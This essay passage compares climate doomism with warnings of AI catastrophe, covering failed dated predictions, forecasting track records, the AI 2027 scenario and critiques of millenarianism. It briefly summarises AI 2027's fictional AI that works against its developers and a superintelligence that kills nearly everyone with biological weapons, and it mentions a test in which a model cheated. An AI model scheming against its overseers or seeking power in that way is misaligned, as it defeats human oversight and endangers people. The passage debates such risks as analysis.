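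Several people replied to Yudkowsky that aiming for dignity felt like giving up, and that they would work harder for a future they wanted. Despair could also be self-fulfilling, since fewer people may join a field if they are told they will fail. A reader of MIRI's 2024 strategy later pressed this point, counting only ten to twenty people who had ever tried an original approach to alignment, which is weak evidence that the problem is beyond human ability.

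Still others saw the post as a performance of despair, written partly for Yudkowsky's own relief. They had some reason to complain about the title, which attributed the strategy to MIRI although his colleagues' estimates of the risk varied widely. *Success without dignity* describes a more hopeful path, in which people first get roughly human-level AI under control and then use it to help with what follows. On that view, humanity might survive without the heroic effort that Yudkowsky thought necessary.

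Yudkowsky's defenders pointed out that people who feel hopeless often do nothing. One remedy is to believe, falsely, that success is likely, but a false belief about one's chances tends to distort other decisions. Yudkowsky's remedy was to change the goal and keep the beliefs, as soldiers do when they resolve to fight to the last without expecting to win. A colleague at MIRI suggested that people try both attitudes and keep whichever worked for them. That seems sensible, because neither side had better evidence than introspection about which attitude makes people work harder.

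### What they did next

In the 2022 post, Yudkowsky predicted that nobody would listen to people like him. Within a year, he had reason to doubt this. ChatGPT had made AI a common topic of conversation, and in March 2023 *Time* published his article calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, which was the magazine's most visited page for a week. When Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader of the US Senate, held a forum on AI that year, he opened it by asking the guests for their P(doom).

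MIRI responded by putting policy and public communication ahead of research. Soares had already written in 2020 that its latest research programme had "largely failed". MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the staff had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development. The strategy update still described policy efforts as "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan the staff knew of looked worse. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was what MIRI did best and that technical evidence would persuade officials better than philosophical arguments.

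In the communications plan that followed in May 2024, MIRI said bluntly that it wanted the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide or, failing that, to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop it later. MIRI planned to write a short book for the public and leave protests to others. By the end of the year, it did not know how many of the donors who had funded its alignment research would fund this new work.

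The change partly vindicates the 2022 post, in which Yudkowsky urged people to stay ready for luck they couldn't foresee. It also suggests he was too confident, because his prediction that a less careful company would carry on didn't allow for an international halt.

Bendell also became more political. *Breaking Together* (Bendell, 2023) followed two years of work with a team of researchers and reflects his view by then that collapse was already under way. The book blames monetary systems for driving people to harm nature and one another, and proposes an "ecolibertarian" agenda, which combines ecology with a distrust of central authority. One chapter promises "Freedom from fake green globalists". The book also added a fifth question to Deep Adaptation, reclamation, which asks what people can take back from the systems that dominate them. Bendell (2025) writes in *The 5Rs of Deep Adaptation*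 that he added it partly because some people's dependence on those systems led them to overlook chances to resist harm.

MIRI and Bendell want nearly opposite things from governments. MIRI's plan needs states strong enough to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Bendell expects "panicking elites" to use the crisis to control people. He already had this fear in 2019, when his own readers began asking for draconian measures.

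## What happened when predicted dates passed?

Many predictions of climate catastrophe named a year, and some of those years have passed. A few forecasters gave a year for human extinction. More often the year was a deadline for action, which people turned into a prediction of doom as they repeated it. Some early AI predictions also passed their dates without coming true, but in the past two years most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve.

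### McPherson's ten years

On 24 November 2016, Guy McPherson told the New Zealand television host Paul Henry, "I can't imagine there will be a human on the planet in ten years." In the transcript, which McPherson (2016) published as *Born in Captivity*, Henry asks whether he heard correctly, and McPherson replies that people don't even have ten years. When Henry presses him for a best guess at the end, he declines to give one.

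Failed prophets usually push their dates back. McPherson at first brought his forward.

| When McPherson spoke | What he expected |
|---|---|
| October 2014 | Extinction within 40 years unless people gave up modern civilisation |
| June 2015 | 10 to 20 years left at best, with mass deaths possible in 18 months |
| November 2016 | Nobody left in ten years |
| March 2018 | Extinction by 2026, perhaps sooner |

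Only the 2014 version of his prediction, which Pacific Media Watch's *NZ* (2014) covered, allowed that people might escape. In the 2015 lecture described in Eugene Weekly's *Radical Predictions*, he spoke of "our 99 percent certainty of death". He still gave 2026 as the date in Newshub's *Scientists secretly believe we're all going to die soon* (2018).

McPherson also told Henry that within those ten years the temperature would come close to its highest in two billion years. That would have required more than ten degrees of warming, since the Earth was at least that much warmer 50 million years ago. The planet actually warmed by about 0.3 degrees. Anyone could therefore have seen within two or three years that the temperature forecast was failing, well before the deadline for human extinction.

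Climate scientists rejected McPherson's claim at once. James Renwick of Victoria University of Wellington said in Newshub's *Humans 'don't have 10 years' left thanks to climate change* (2016) that the consequences of warming could be catastrophic, but that people would certainly not die out in ten years "or even 1000 years". He argued this at more length in a commentary, *Guy McPherson and the end of humanity (not)*. Scott Johnson, a science writer quoted in Eugene Weekly, reduced McPherson's argument to "positive feedbacks exist, ergo extinction", which wrongly assumes that every positive feedback causes runaway warming.

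In June 2026, Worrall (2026) mocked McPherson's ten-year extinction prediction in *Oh No, We're All Dead*, on the climate-sceptic blog Watts Up With That, though the ten years still had more than five months to run. On the day they ended, McPherson (2026) wrote in *Uninhabitable Earth Draws Near* that he was "pleasantly surprised" to find people still here. He admitted, "I have incorrectly predicted our extinction based on the work of other scholars." This puts too much of the blame on those scholars. He had collected their findings about feedbacks, but the extinction date was his own, and in 2015 the climate scientist Phil Mote had said that no expert he had read used such language. McPherson set no new date, but he still thinks the future may be short.

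### Arctic ice, Greta Thunberg and "12 years"

Better-qualified people have also made dated predictions that failed. Peter Wadhams, the physicist Bendell relied on, predicted in 2012 that the Arctic Ocean would lose its summer ice by 2015 or 2016. Scientists call the ocean ice-free when less than a million square kilometres of ice remain, and in September 2016 there were still more than four million. Wadhams had assumed that a steep fall in the ice's volume would continue. But thin ice lets more of the ocean's heat escape, so it grows faster in winter than thick ice, and this growth slows the loss.

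Al Gore, the former US vice-president, told the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen that there was a 75% chance of an ice-free Arctic summer within five to seven years. He attributed the figure to the oceanographer Wieslaw Maslowski, who told *The Times* that he did not know how Gore had arrived at it.

Mainstream forecasts, by contrast, had underestimated how fast Arctic ice would shrink. Julienne Stroeve and colleagues found in 2007 that summer ice was shrinking about 30 years ahead of the average of the models used for that year's IPCC report. In 2021 the IPCC projected at least one practically ice-free September before 2050. Wadhams was right that the ice was declining faster than the models had projected, but he was badly wrong about how soon it would disappear.

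Greta Thunberg's best-known failed date came from an article about a scientist's remarks on the Arctic. In June 2018, when she was 15 and had not yet begun her school strike, Thunberg tweeted a link to the article and repeated its claim that a top scientist was warning that "climate change will wipe out all of humanity" unless people stopped using fossil fuels "over the next five years". She had deleted the tweet by March 2023, when critics were circulating copies as a prediction that humanity would end that year.

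The scientist was James Anderson, an atmospheric chemist at Harvard. In a talk that *Forbes* covered in January 2018, he had said that industry had to be transformed within five years, in an effort on the scale of the Second World War. He did not predict that everyone would otherwise die. The article turned his deadline for action into a threat of extinction, and Thunberg's critics then treated the deadline as the extinction date. Anderson did wrongly predict that the chance of any permanent Arctic ice surviving after 2022 was "essentially zero". Some of it survived.

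The phrase "12 years" came from the IPCC's October 2018 report on 1.5 degrees of warming. The IPCC found that keeping warming to 1.5 degrees with little or no overshoot would require cutting net carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030. *The Guardian* reported this as having 12 years to limit a climate catastrophe. In January 2019 the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said young people felt that "the world is going to end in 12 years" if nobody dealt with climate change. She later said that only someone with the social intelligence of a sea sponge would take the statement literally.

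Many protesters took the 2030 date in the IPCC's 2018 report as a deadline for catastrophe. In spring 2019 Myles Allen, a lead author of the report, asked them to stop saying that something globally bad would happen that year, because the IPCC had not drawn a line at 1.5 degrees beyond which lay "climate dragons". Emissions have risen since 2018, so countries would now have to roughly halve them in four years to meet the target, and they will almost certainly fail. The world will then be hotter than governments promised, but this won't refute the IPCC, which said only what meeting the target would take.

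### Seventy-nine forecasts of apocalypse

David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University collected 79 forecasts of climate apocalypse for a 2021 paper, *Apocalypse Now?* The oldest dated from around the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the predicted dates had passed for 48 of them (61%), and Rode and Fischbeck judged all 48 wrong. About 43% of the 79 forecasts did not mention uncertainty. Scientists acknowledged it much more often than other forecasters did.

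Forecasters also kept placing the apocalypse about two decades away. The 11 forecasts made before 2000 put it an average of 22 years ahead, and the 68 later ones an average of 21. Rode and Fischbeck named the biologist Paul Ehrlich and Prince Charles, now King Charles III, as forecasters who repeatedly replaced expired dates with new ones.

AI predictions have followed a similar pattern. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some of them from the 1950s and 1960s, and found that over a third put it 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. A date about 20 years away is near enough to seem urgent, but the forecaster may have retired by the time it arrives.

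Rode and Fischbeck's count is good evidence that confident dates for the apocalypse deserve little trust. But the 48 expired forecasts were not necessarily all wrong, because a deadline for action can pass without anyone learning whether it was right. In 1989, for instance, the UN official Noel Brown warned that rising seas could wipe out entire nations if the world did not reverse global warming by 2000. He meant that 2000 was the last chance to save them, though critics often quote him as predicting that they would vanish by then. The sea may yet cover some low-lying islands. A fair criticism of deadlines like Brown's is that they are so hard to prove wrong that people can issue a new one every decade.

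Rode and Fischbeck selected only apocalyptic forecasts, so their results don't describe climate science as a whole. In a 2020 study, Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues compared 17 projections from climate models published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed. Ten matched the observations, and 14 did once the researchers accounted for differences between assumed and actual emissions. Climate modellers were therefore forecasting temperatures fairly well during the same period in which some campaigners were predicting the end of the world.

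### Yudkowsky's early dates

In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then about 20, expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to kill everyone unless something prevented it. Two years later he thought his small institute could build an AI that would surpass people "between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". He did not yet expect such an AI to be lethal.

Yudkowsky has since disowned these views, telling readers to treat anything he wrote before 2002 as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named" Eliezer Yudkowsky. Few people would want to be judged by what they believed at 20, and he changed his mind publicly. But the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in 2022 that the early record is still relevant, because Yudkowsky had been very confident of a sudden and fatal breakthrough on thin evidence, and his later case had a similar form. The early record is a reasonable ground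 for discounting his confidence, but not for deciding whether his later arguments are sound.

Yudkowsky's record since then is better. In 2021 he and Paul Christiano each estimated the chance that by 2025 an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. AI systems did it in July 2025. Both had considered it unlikely, but Yudkowsky's estimate was closer.

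Eliezer Yudkowsky now avoids naming a year for catastrophe, with one partial exception. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan bet him that AI would not end the world before 2030. Caplan paid him $100 in advance, because Yudkowsky could not collect if the world ended. If the world still exists on 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, with Eli Lifland, the blogger Scott Alexander and two others. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. The company's AI agents are clumsy but useful in 2025, and in 2026 they speed up its own research. Early in 2027 Chinese spies steal its best model, and by spring OpenBrain has an AI that codes better than any person. By September it has one that surpasses the best human AI researchers,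 and staff find evidence that this system is working against them.

The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps going because it fears losing to China. Superintelligence arrives within months, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company shuts down the suspect system and builds safer ones, which leaves a small committee with extraordinary power.

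Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* as a prediction of doom in 2027, although nobody dies of AI in the scenario until later. Kokotajlo also didn't think 2027 was more likely than not. By the time of publication, his median date for AI that matches human experts was 2028. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes the scenario as a modal forecast rather than a median one, meaning that it shows the single most likely timing. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of such AI arriving was 20% in 2027, 15% in each of the next two years, and smaller in every year after that. The most likely year would be 2027, but the median would be the end of 2029, and there would be an 80% chance that the AI didn't arrive in 2027.

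In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the AI 2027 scenario's first-year predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In the scenario, the share of problems AI could solve in a standard programming test rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than the scenario's forecast. In July they raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75%.

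The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 75% when they averaged individual predictions instead of categories, though they considered that a worse measure. In the scenario, coding becomes fully automatic at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and superintelligence arrives at the end of that year. At 65% of that speed, the 21 months would become about 32, so coding would become fully automatic in late 2027 and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing to slow, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

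By then both had already moved their personal forecasts later, and they soon moved them earlier again. The table shows their median dates for two milestones: AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers and AI that could replace all its human researchers.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Replaces engineers | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
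| April 2026 | Replaces engineers | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Replaces researchers | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Replaces researchers | 2027 | 2027 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained the April change mainly by METR's measure of the length of coding tasks AI can complete, based on how long the tasks take a person. They now thought this length was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he thought AI would need to handle before it could replace engineers, from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at his new rate this change alone brought the date forward by around six months.

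The November change followed METR's estimate of how far research had sped up at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. On that measure, reality was five months ahead of the scenario. They forecast that AI able to replace human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

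Forecasters who only ever postpone their predicted catastrophe are probably protecting a belief. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates in both directions and published their reasons, as people do when they are following evidence. But dates that move by a year or more within months can't be very precise. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one they now inferred. They do not yet know why the model was wrong. Their new forecast relies partly on the same model, without the runs that did not match METR's figures, and partly on simple extrapolations, which range from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

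By the end of 2027, it should be clear whether AI companies still need human researchers. If they do, and nobody has slowed the work, the November forecast will have failed. If governments or companies do slow it, as Lifland and colleagues want, the forecast will go untested, because it applies only if there is no slowdown.

### Who underestimated AI?

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared AI forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that experts had underestimated it too. Company leaders had expected progress to be a little faster than it was. When they predicted something within six months, a person who allowed six to 18 months would have done well.

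Todd included his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. An Anthropic mathematician used Claude to prove one, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, about 28 years earlier than that guess. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

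He thinks many forecasters, including himself, went wrong because AI had begun to improve faster in 2024 and they couldn't tell whether this would last. He had often picked a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued.

Most people in Todd's comparison, himself included, correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic output by now. However, AI has become much better at difficult tasks than forecasters expected. This is mixed evidence for predictions of an AI takeover. The rapid progress makes it more plausible that AI will soon have superhuman ability, but the small economic effect shows that ability does not automatically turn into power over the world.

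### Does a failed prophecy strengthen belief?

Many people assume that believers become more fervent when a prophecy fails. The idea comes from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They studied followers of Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who said aliens had told her of a great flood on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue the faithful beforehand.

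When neither the saucers nor the flood came, Martin received a new message that the group had spread so much light that the flood had been called off. According to Festinger and his colleagues, people who had avoided publicity then began to seek it. They argued that the failure had caused cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, and that the followers relieved it by recruiting others who would agree with them. They expected this only if the believers held the belief deeply, had made sacrifices for it that were hard to undo, and had other believers to support them. The prediction also had to be specific enough to fail, and the believers had to recognise that it had failed.

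Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, found that Festinger's newly opened papers contradict the original account. Martin's followers had been recruiting for months before the predicted flood. They had sent announcements to magazines, planned a book and pressed visiting teenagers to join. On 18 December, Riecken himself noted "a great deal of proselytizing". After the predicted date passed, the group broke up. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected a physical rescue, and none of the 24 volumes of her later teachings defends the prophecy.

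The researchers had also influenced what they were supposed to observe. The group regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry", and he played along. On the night the prediction failed, he openly expressed doubt and walked out, then returned and said his doubts were gone. Festinger recorded that Martin brightened and began to write. She wrote the message cancelling the flood.

Kelly cites earlier research on a Pentecostal group that did not start recruiting after its predicted apocalypse did not happen, and on a Baha'i sect that lost members and enthusiasm. In a companion paper, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly argues that scholars overestimate how often such groups survive because the survivors are easier to find. In the published cases, the most common outcome was that the group ended. Groups that drew their prophecy from an accepted source such as the Bible did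 better than those that relied on one person's revelations.

Kelly's critics mostly accept that the original study was badly flawed. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas says Kelly focused too narrowly on recruitment, since Martin and her closest followers became more committed to UFO belief in general. Kelly doesn't deny that they kept believing in aliens, but he considers only the failed prophecy and the message that replaced it. Gulyas's broader test seems more useful for understanding people like McPherson, who gave up a date but kept the belief behind it.

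In *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), the psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones respond to a *New Yorker* article rather than to Kelly, but their points apply to him too. They point out that dissonance theory never implied that belief always grows stronger or stays that way, and that thousands of experiments have tested the theory since. In one, Christians read an article denying that Jesus was the son of God, and those who accepted it as genuine later believed more strongly in his divinity. That supports dissonance as a reaction in individuals, but it doesn't make the story about Martin's group any more reliable.

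A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* added that Festinger's team fit their own theory rather well, since they met contrary evidence, misreported it and tried to win converts. Professional ambition would explain their behavior just as easily.

There are examples of reinterpretation in climate doomism. Bendell decided that the collapse he had predicted was already under way, and McPherson blamed other scholars. These cases don't show how common reinterpretation is or what the two men's followers did. Kelly's work is a good reason not to assume that a missed date will make doomers more numerous or more fervent, or that someone who still worries afterward is behaving like a cultist.

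### The "same playbook" argument

Some commentators in 2026 have used the failed climate dates to dismiss warnings about AI. They argue that activists predicted the end of the world for decades, that it never came, and that AI doomers are now using the same tactics of short deadlines, alarming numbers and demands for government control.

The argument can be given a number. Suppose someone treats AI doom as one more forecast from the same source as Rode and Fischbeck's 48 failures. A standard rule for such cases, from the mathematician Laplace, puts the chance that the next one succeeds at:

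**1 ÷ (number of failures + 2) = 1 ÷ 50 = 2%**

Even on these terms, a 2% chance of catastrophe would be far too high to ignore, and it is several times the superforecasters' figure for extinction by 2100. The rule also assumes that all the forecasts are alike, but predictions of AI doom and climate apocalypse concern different mechanisms and come mostly from different people. Wadhams's mistake about how ice regrows is not evidence about whether developers can control a machine that is better than they are at research.

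The failed dates also don't represent climate warnings in general, which undermines the commentators' argument. McPherson was on the fringe, and mainstream temperature projections did well. One field's record is weak evidence about warnings in another, and if a bad record counted against those warnings, the climate modellers' good record should count in their favour.

Many AI warnings give no date. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction applies only if someone builds superintelligence, and nobody has, so it remains untested. That doesn't make it more credible, and a warning that no ordinary event could contradict deserves extra scrutiny.

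Nobody would survive to confirm a correct extinction forecast, so any expired one that people can check must have failed, whether the danger was imaginary or humanity was lucky. Survivors could have confirmed forecasts of famine or social collapse, so the failure of those forecasts is better evidence that the forecasters were wrong.

The best available test of a forecast is whether its earlier steps happen. McPherson predicted an extraordinary rise in temperature, which did not happen. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would speed up AI research, and it has, roughly on time. That success is a reason to take its forecasts for the next year or two of AI development seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI will turn against people, a step on which no forecaster has a track record yet.

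## Is it fair to call these movements millenarian?

Many critics would compare climate doomism and AI doom to end-times religion even if no predicted date had ever passed without catastrophe. They object to the structure of the belief, in which a few people see that a corrupt world is about to end. The usual word for such beliefs is "millenarian", which refers to the thousand-year reign of Christ after his return in the Book of Revelation.

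### Norman Cohn's five criteria

Scholars often use the British historian Norman Cohn's definition of millenarianism. According to *Norman Cohn*, an entry in CDAMM, an online dictionary of apocalyptic movements, he defined millenarians as people who expect a salvation that is collective, terrestrial, imminent, total and miraculous. His book *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957) traced European sects from the eleventh to the sixteenth century, many of whose preachers promised the poor a perfect world.

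| Criterion | What it means | Climate collapse belief | AI doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective | The faithful enjoy salvation as a group | Fails, since belief saves nobody | Fails, since believers would die too |
| Terrestrial | It happens on this earth, not in heaven | The disaster does, but few expect salvation | The disaster does, and some hope for a paradise on Earth, in space or inside computers |
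| Imminent | It comes soon and suddenly | Fits McPherson, but not Bendell's later view of a slow process | Fits many forecasts, though some people expect a gradual loss of control |
| Total | Life becomes perfect, not just better | Fails, since the change is for the worse | Extinction is total, but perfection belongs to a rival outcome |
| Miraculous | Supernatural powers help bring it about | Fails | Fails, unless a superintelligence counts as a god |

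All five criteria describe salvation, so a belief that offers none can't strictly meet them. That rules out most climate doomism. McPherson offers no paradise. Some of Bendell's readers hope for kinder, more local communities that grow their own food, but these would still be far from perfect.

AI futurism often promises a paradise, as millenarian movements do. Nick Bostrom, who brought the case for AI risk to academics, also wrote "Letter from Utopia", in which a being from the future describes pleasure so plentiful that people sprinkle it in their tea. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to speed up superintelligence before he came to fear it. But people like him see ruin and paradise as alternative outcomes. In Revelation, by contrast, the time of suffering leads to the kingdom, so a believer may welcome it. If superintelligence kills everyone, nothing good follows for humanity, so an AI doomer has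 no reason to look forward to it.

Cohn himself applied the idea more loosely. He thought Nazism and Soviet Communism had revived medieval end-time fantasies, although neither relied on the supernatural. According to CDAMM, the features he saw in both included an elect race or class destined to triumph, enemies with immense powers, and prophecies that could not be wrong. AI doomers attribute immense powers to an enemy, but they don't expect to triumph.

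Even this looser definition has problems. It doesn't require a miracle, so most revolutions would qualify. Some reviewers also disliked Cohn's psychoanalytic explanations, and he eventually decided that psychoanalysis could not explain social phenomena. He had been most interested in the urge to purify the world by killing people whom believers saw as evil. Neither climate doomism nor AI doom includes this idea, so the label suggests a murderous fanaticism that the beliefs don't justify.

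### The case against AI doom

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, developed the comparison at length in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008). He identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation from the world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people into purified bodies fit to live there. He found all three in popular books on robotics and AI, mainly those by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. Both expected people to copy their minds into machines and live forever. They saw evolution, rather than God, as the guarantee of this future.

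The likeness is close, but Geraci was describing people like Moravec and Kurzweil, who looked forward to intelligent machines. Extending his findings to people who dread such machines requires a further argument.

The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru group seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism, under the acronym TESCREAL. Wallens (2026), in *The End of the World As We (Don’t) Know It*, summarises their claim that the seven share a dream of perfecting humanity through technology and have roots in twentieth-century eugenics. Torres, a former supporter of these ideas, argues that AI doomers and AI enthusiasts want the same utopia and disagree mainly about how dangerous the route to it is. Salon (2024) adds that rationalists and effective altruists helped found and fund the AI companies, which critics also cite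 when arguing that talk of doom serves those companies' interests.

Torres is right about much of the early history of AI doom discourse. Yudkowsky came out of transhumanism, and Bostrom helped lead it. But Hinton and Bengio became worried after decades of building neural networks, and neither took the worry from a utopian movement in his youth. Torres's history can explain why some people were early to expect superintelligence, but it is much less useful for explaining why Hinton and Bengio later agreed with them.

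In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) divides the millenarian story into six stages: the world is fallen, a prophet gives warning, a time of trial follows, humanity comes close to destruction, a higher power intervenes, and utopia begins. In the AI version, mass unemployment is the trial, a deceptive superintelligence resembles the Antichrist, and the researcher who solves alignment is the saviour. Thelot suspects that the people saved would be those rich enough to pay for the technology.

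That last question is worth asking of anyone who promises immortality. The six stages are less convincing, because Thelot fills them by combining two groups who disagree. The promise and the utopia come from the optimists, and the threat comes from the doomers. Thelot writes that both the Christian and the AI story treat the cataclysm as "not only inevitable but necessary for the arrival of paradise". Yudkowsky and Soares think it is neither, since they want a treaty to prevent it. The stages are also so general that they would fit the COVID-19 pandemic, from the early warnings to the vaccine, if utopia were defined modestly.

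In *The Doom Franchise* (2026), Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes his neighbours in the San Francisco Bay Area as a "millenarian death cult" awaiting a machine god. He thinks the only new thing about such groups is that they cite charts and simulations instead of scripture, which makes their guesses look objective. His main precedent is World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which put numbers to Paul Ehrlich's fears about overpopulation. He sees the same habit in climate activists, although he has more sympathy for them.

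Recht is right that a graph can make a weak assumption look solid, as when a forecaster extrapolates far beyond the data, but he is too quick to treat all simulations alike. Ehrlich wrongly expected mass famine in the 1970s, whereas World3's standard run put the collapse in this century, so its date has not passed. Climate models' temperature projections have mostly been accurate.

He also argues that scenarios such as *AI 2027* are "design documents, not forecasts", because they repeat the plans of companies with trillions of dollars to spend. This is his most interesting point, but it fits badly with the rest of his argument. Unlike a deluded cult waiting for a god, a company that spends a fortune to build something powerful may succeed. Recht evidently thinks there is something to fear, since he ends by writing that the technologists' desires "are what should scare us". The companies plan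 to automate research but not to lose control of the result, so the loss of control in the scenario is still a forecast.

### The case against climate apocalypse

In *Why We Disagree About Climate Change* (2009), the geographer Mike Hulme described four myths that shape how people talk about the climate, including one he called "presaging apocalypse". By a myth he meant a story that expresses deep assumptions, whether or not it is true. Hulme accepts that people are warming the planet, but he objects to deadlines and a language of fear, which in his view crowd out other goals and make every problem look like a climate problem.

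Stefan Skrimshire, who studies religion at the University of Leeds, thinks many critics misunderstand apocalyptic belief. Jewish and Christian writers often used visions of the end to urge persecuted people to endure and resist, so an apocalyptic story doesn't have to make people passive. If he is right, we can't tell from the word "apocalyptic" alone whether a climate activist has given up.

Taylor Dotson, who wrote the Breakthrough Institute's essay on the subject, used to be a doomer. He distinguishes predictions from prophecies. A failed prediction should lead the forecaster to reconsider the theory behind it, whereas believers reinterpret a failed prophecy because its main purpose is to tell people how to live. His example is the Millerites, tens of thousands of Americans who waited on hilltops for Christ on 22 October 1844. Most went back to normal life afterwards, but a few founded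 sects that decided they had only misread the signs. Dotson compares apocalyptic environmentalists to those few.

The comparison fits Bendell, who responded to criticism by deciding that the collapse had already begun, but not Wallace-Wells, who lowered his warming forecast when the evidence changed. However, Dotson does identify a revealing mistake in Wallace-Wells's *The Uninhabitable Earth*, which attributes kidney disease among sugarcane workers in El Salvador to a warming climate. Workers in similar jobs seldom get the disease, and the likelier cause is silica in the ash from burnt cane. Heat probably makes it worse, but Wallace-Wells was collecting signs of catastrophe and had little reason to look for another cause.

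Dotson also quotes the historian Christopher Lasch, who thought the apocalyptic imagination was less about doom than about a perfect order emerging from the destruction. By that test, McPherson is barely millenarian. The term better fits radicals who hope the crisis will replace consumer society with something simpler, and most of them don't believe it is too late.

Some of the harm that Dotson and Recht worry about could occur even if the warnings were true. The scientist James Lovelock suggested in 2010 that climate change might require putting "democracy on hold for a while". Recht cites the scholar Sheila Jasanoff, who argues that when experts turn a political choice into a calculation, they shut out everyone who can't do the calculation. Suspending democracy and turning political choices into calculations are both more tempting in a real emergency. Dotson's remedy is to have alarmed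 citizens attend debates about where to put a wind farm, so that they meet reasonable people with incompatible aims.

### What resemblance can and cannot show

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. People can make the same mistake by rejecting a belief because it resembles a religious one. A large asteroid would bring sudden destruction from the sky, much as in Revelation, but astronomers are right to look for one.

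Warnings of nuclear war followed the same pattern. They described sudden, nearly total destruction that might come at any time, and Winston Churchill spoke to Parliament about what would happen "if God wearied of mankind". But the bombs existed, and in 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to using them. Anyone judging how great the danger was had to study missiles and the people who controlled them.

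Rapid change may not be enough to make people imagine a technological apocalypse. From about the 1860s, trains, mass production and electric light transformed city life. Yet Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) finds almost no fear at the time that technology would end the world. The closest was a worry that coal would run out. Dotson notes that nineteenth-century writers were preoccupied with comet strikes, so they knew the apocalyptic story but seldom applied it to machines, perhaps because no machine they knew of could have destroyed civilisation. This is only one period, but it suggests that such fears depend partly on what the technology can do.

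A belief's origin does matter when people are relying on someone else's word. How far a warning should move a listener depends on how much likelier the warning is if the danger is real:

**odds after the warning = odds before it × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of it if the danger is not real)**

Suppose, with invented figures, that a listener starts with a 5% estimate of some danger. If experts would warn of it 80% of the time when it was real and 10% of the time when it was not, their warning should raise the estimate to about 30%. But if the story were so attractive that they would warn 90% of the time when the danger was real and 60% of the time when it was not, their warning should raise the estimate only to about 7%.

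So the charge of millenarianism, if true, can cancel most of a warning's effect, but it can't push the listener's estimate below the 5% they started with. Thelot concludes that the parallels with religion make AI warnings "of less concern in the making of policy", but parallels alone could at most return policymakers to what they would have thought without the warnings. To go lower, they would need evidence against the danger itself. The charge is also a reason to doubt only what people say, not a thermometer reading or the record of a test in which a model cheated.

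### Can a familiar story protect a mistake?

A more careful critic can argue that a familiar story makes weak evidence persuasive and protects a group from correction, without claiming that the belief is false because it sounds religious. Unlike the label "millenarian", this claim about how people reason can be tested.

The kidney example shows how the first half might work. In the second half, believers treat disagreement as further evidence that they are right. When climate scientists criticised Wallace-Wells, the writer Genevieve Guenther replied that they were too timid to imagine how bad things could get. Some scientists may well be timid, but someone who attributes every expert's caution to timidity will never learn from cautious experts.

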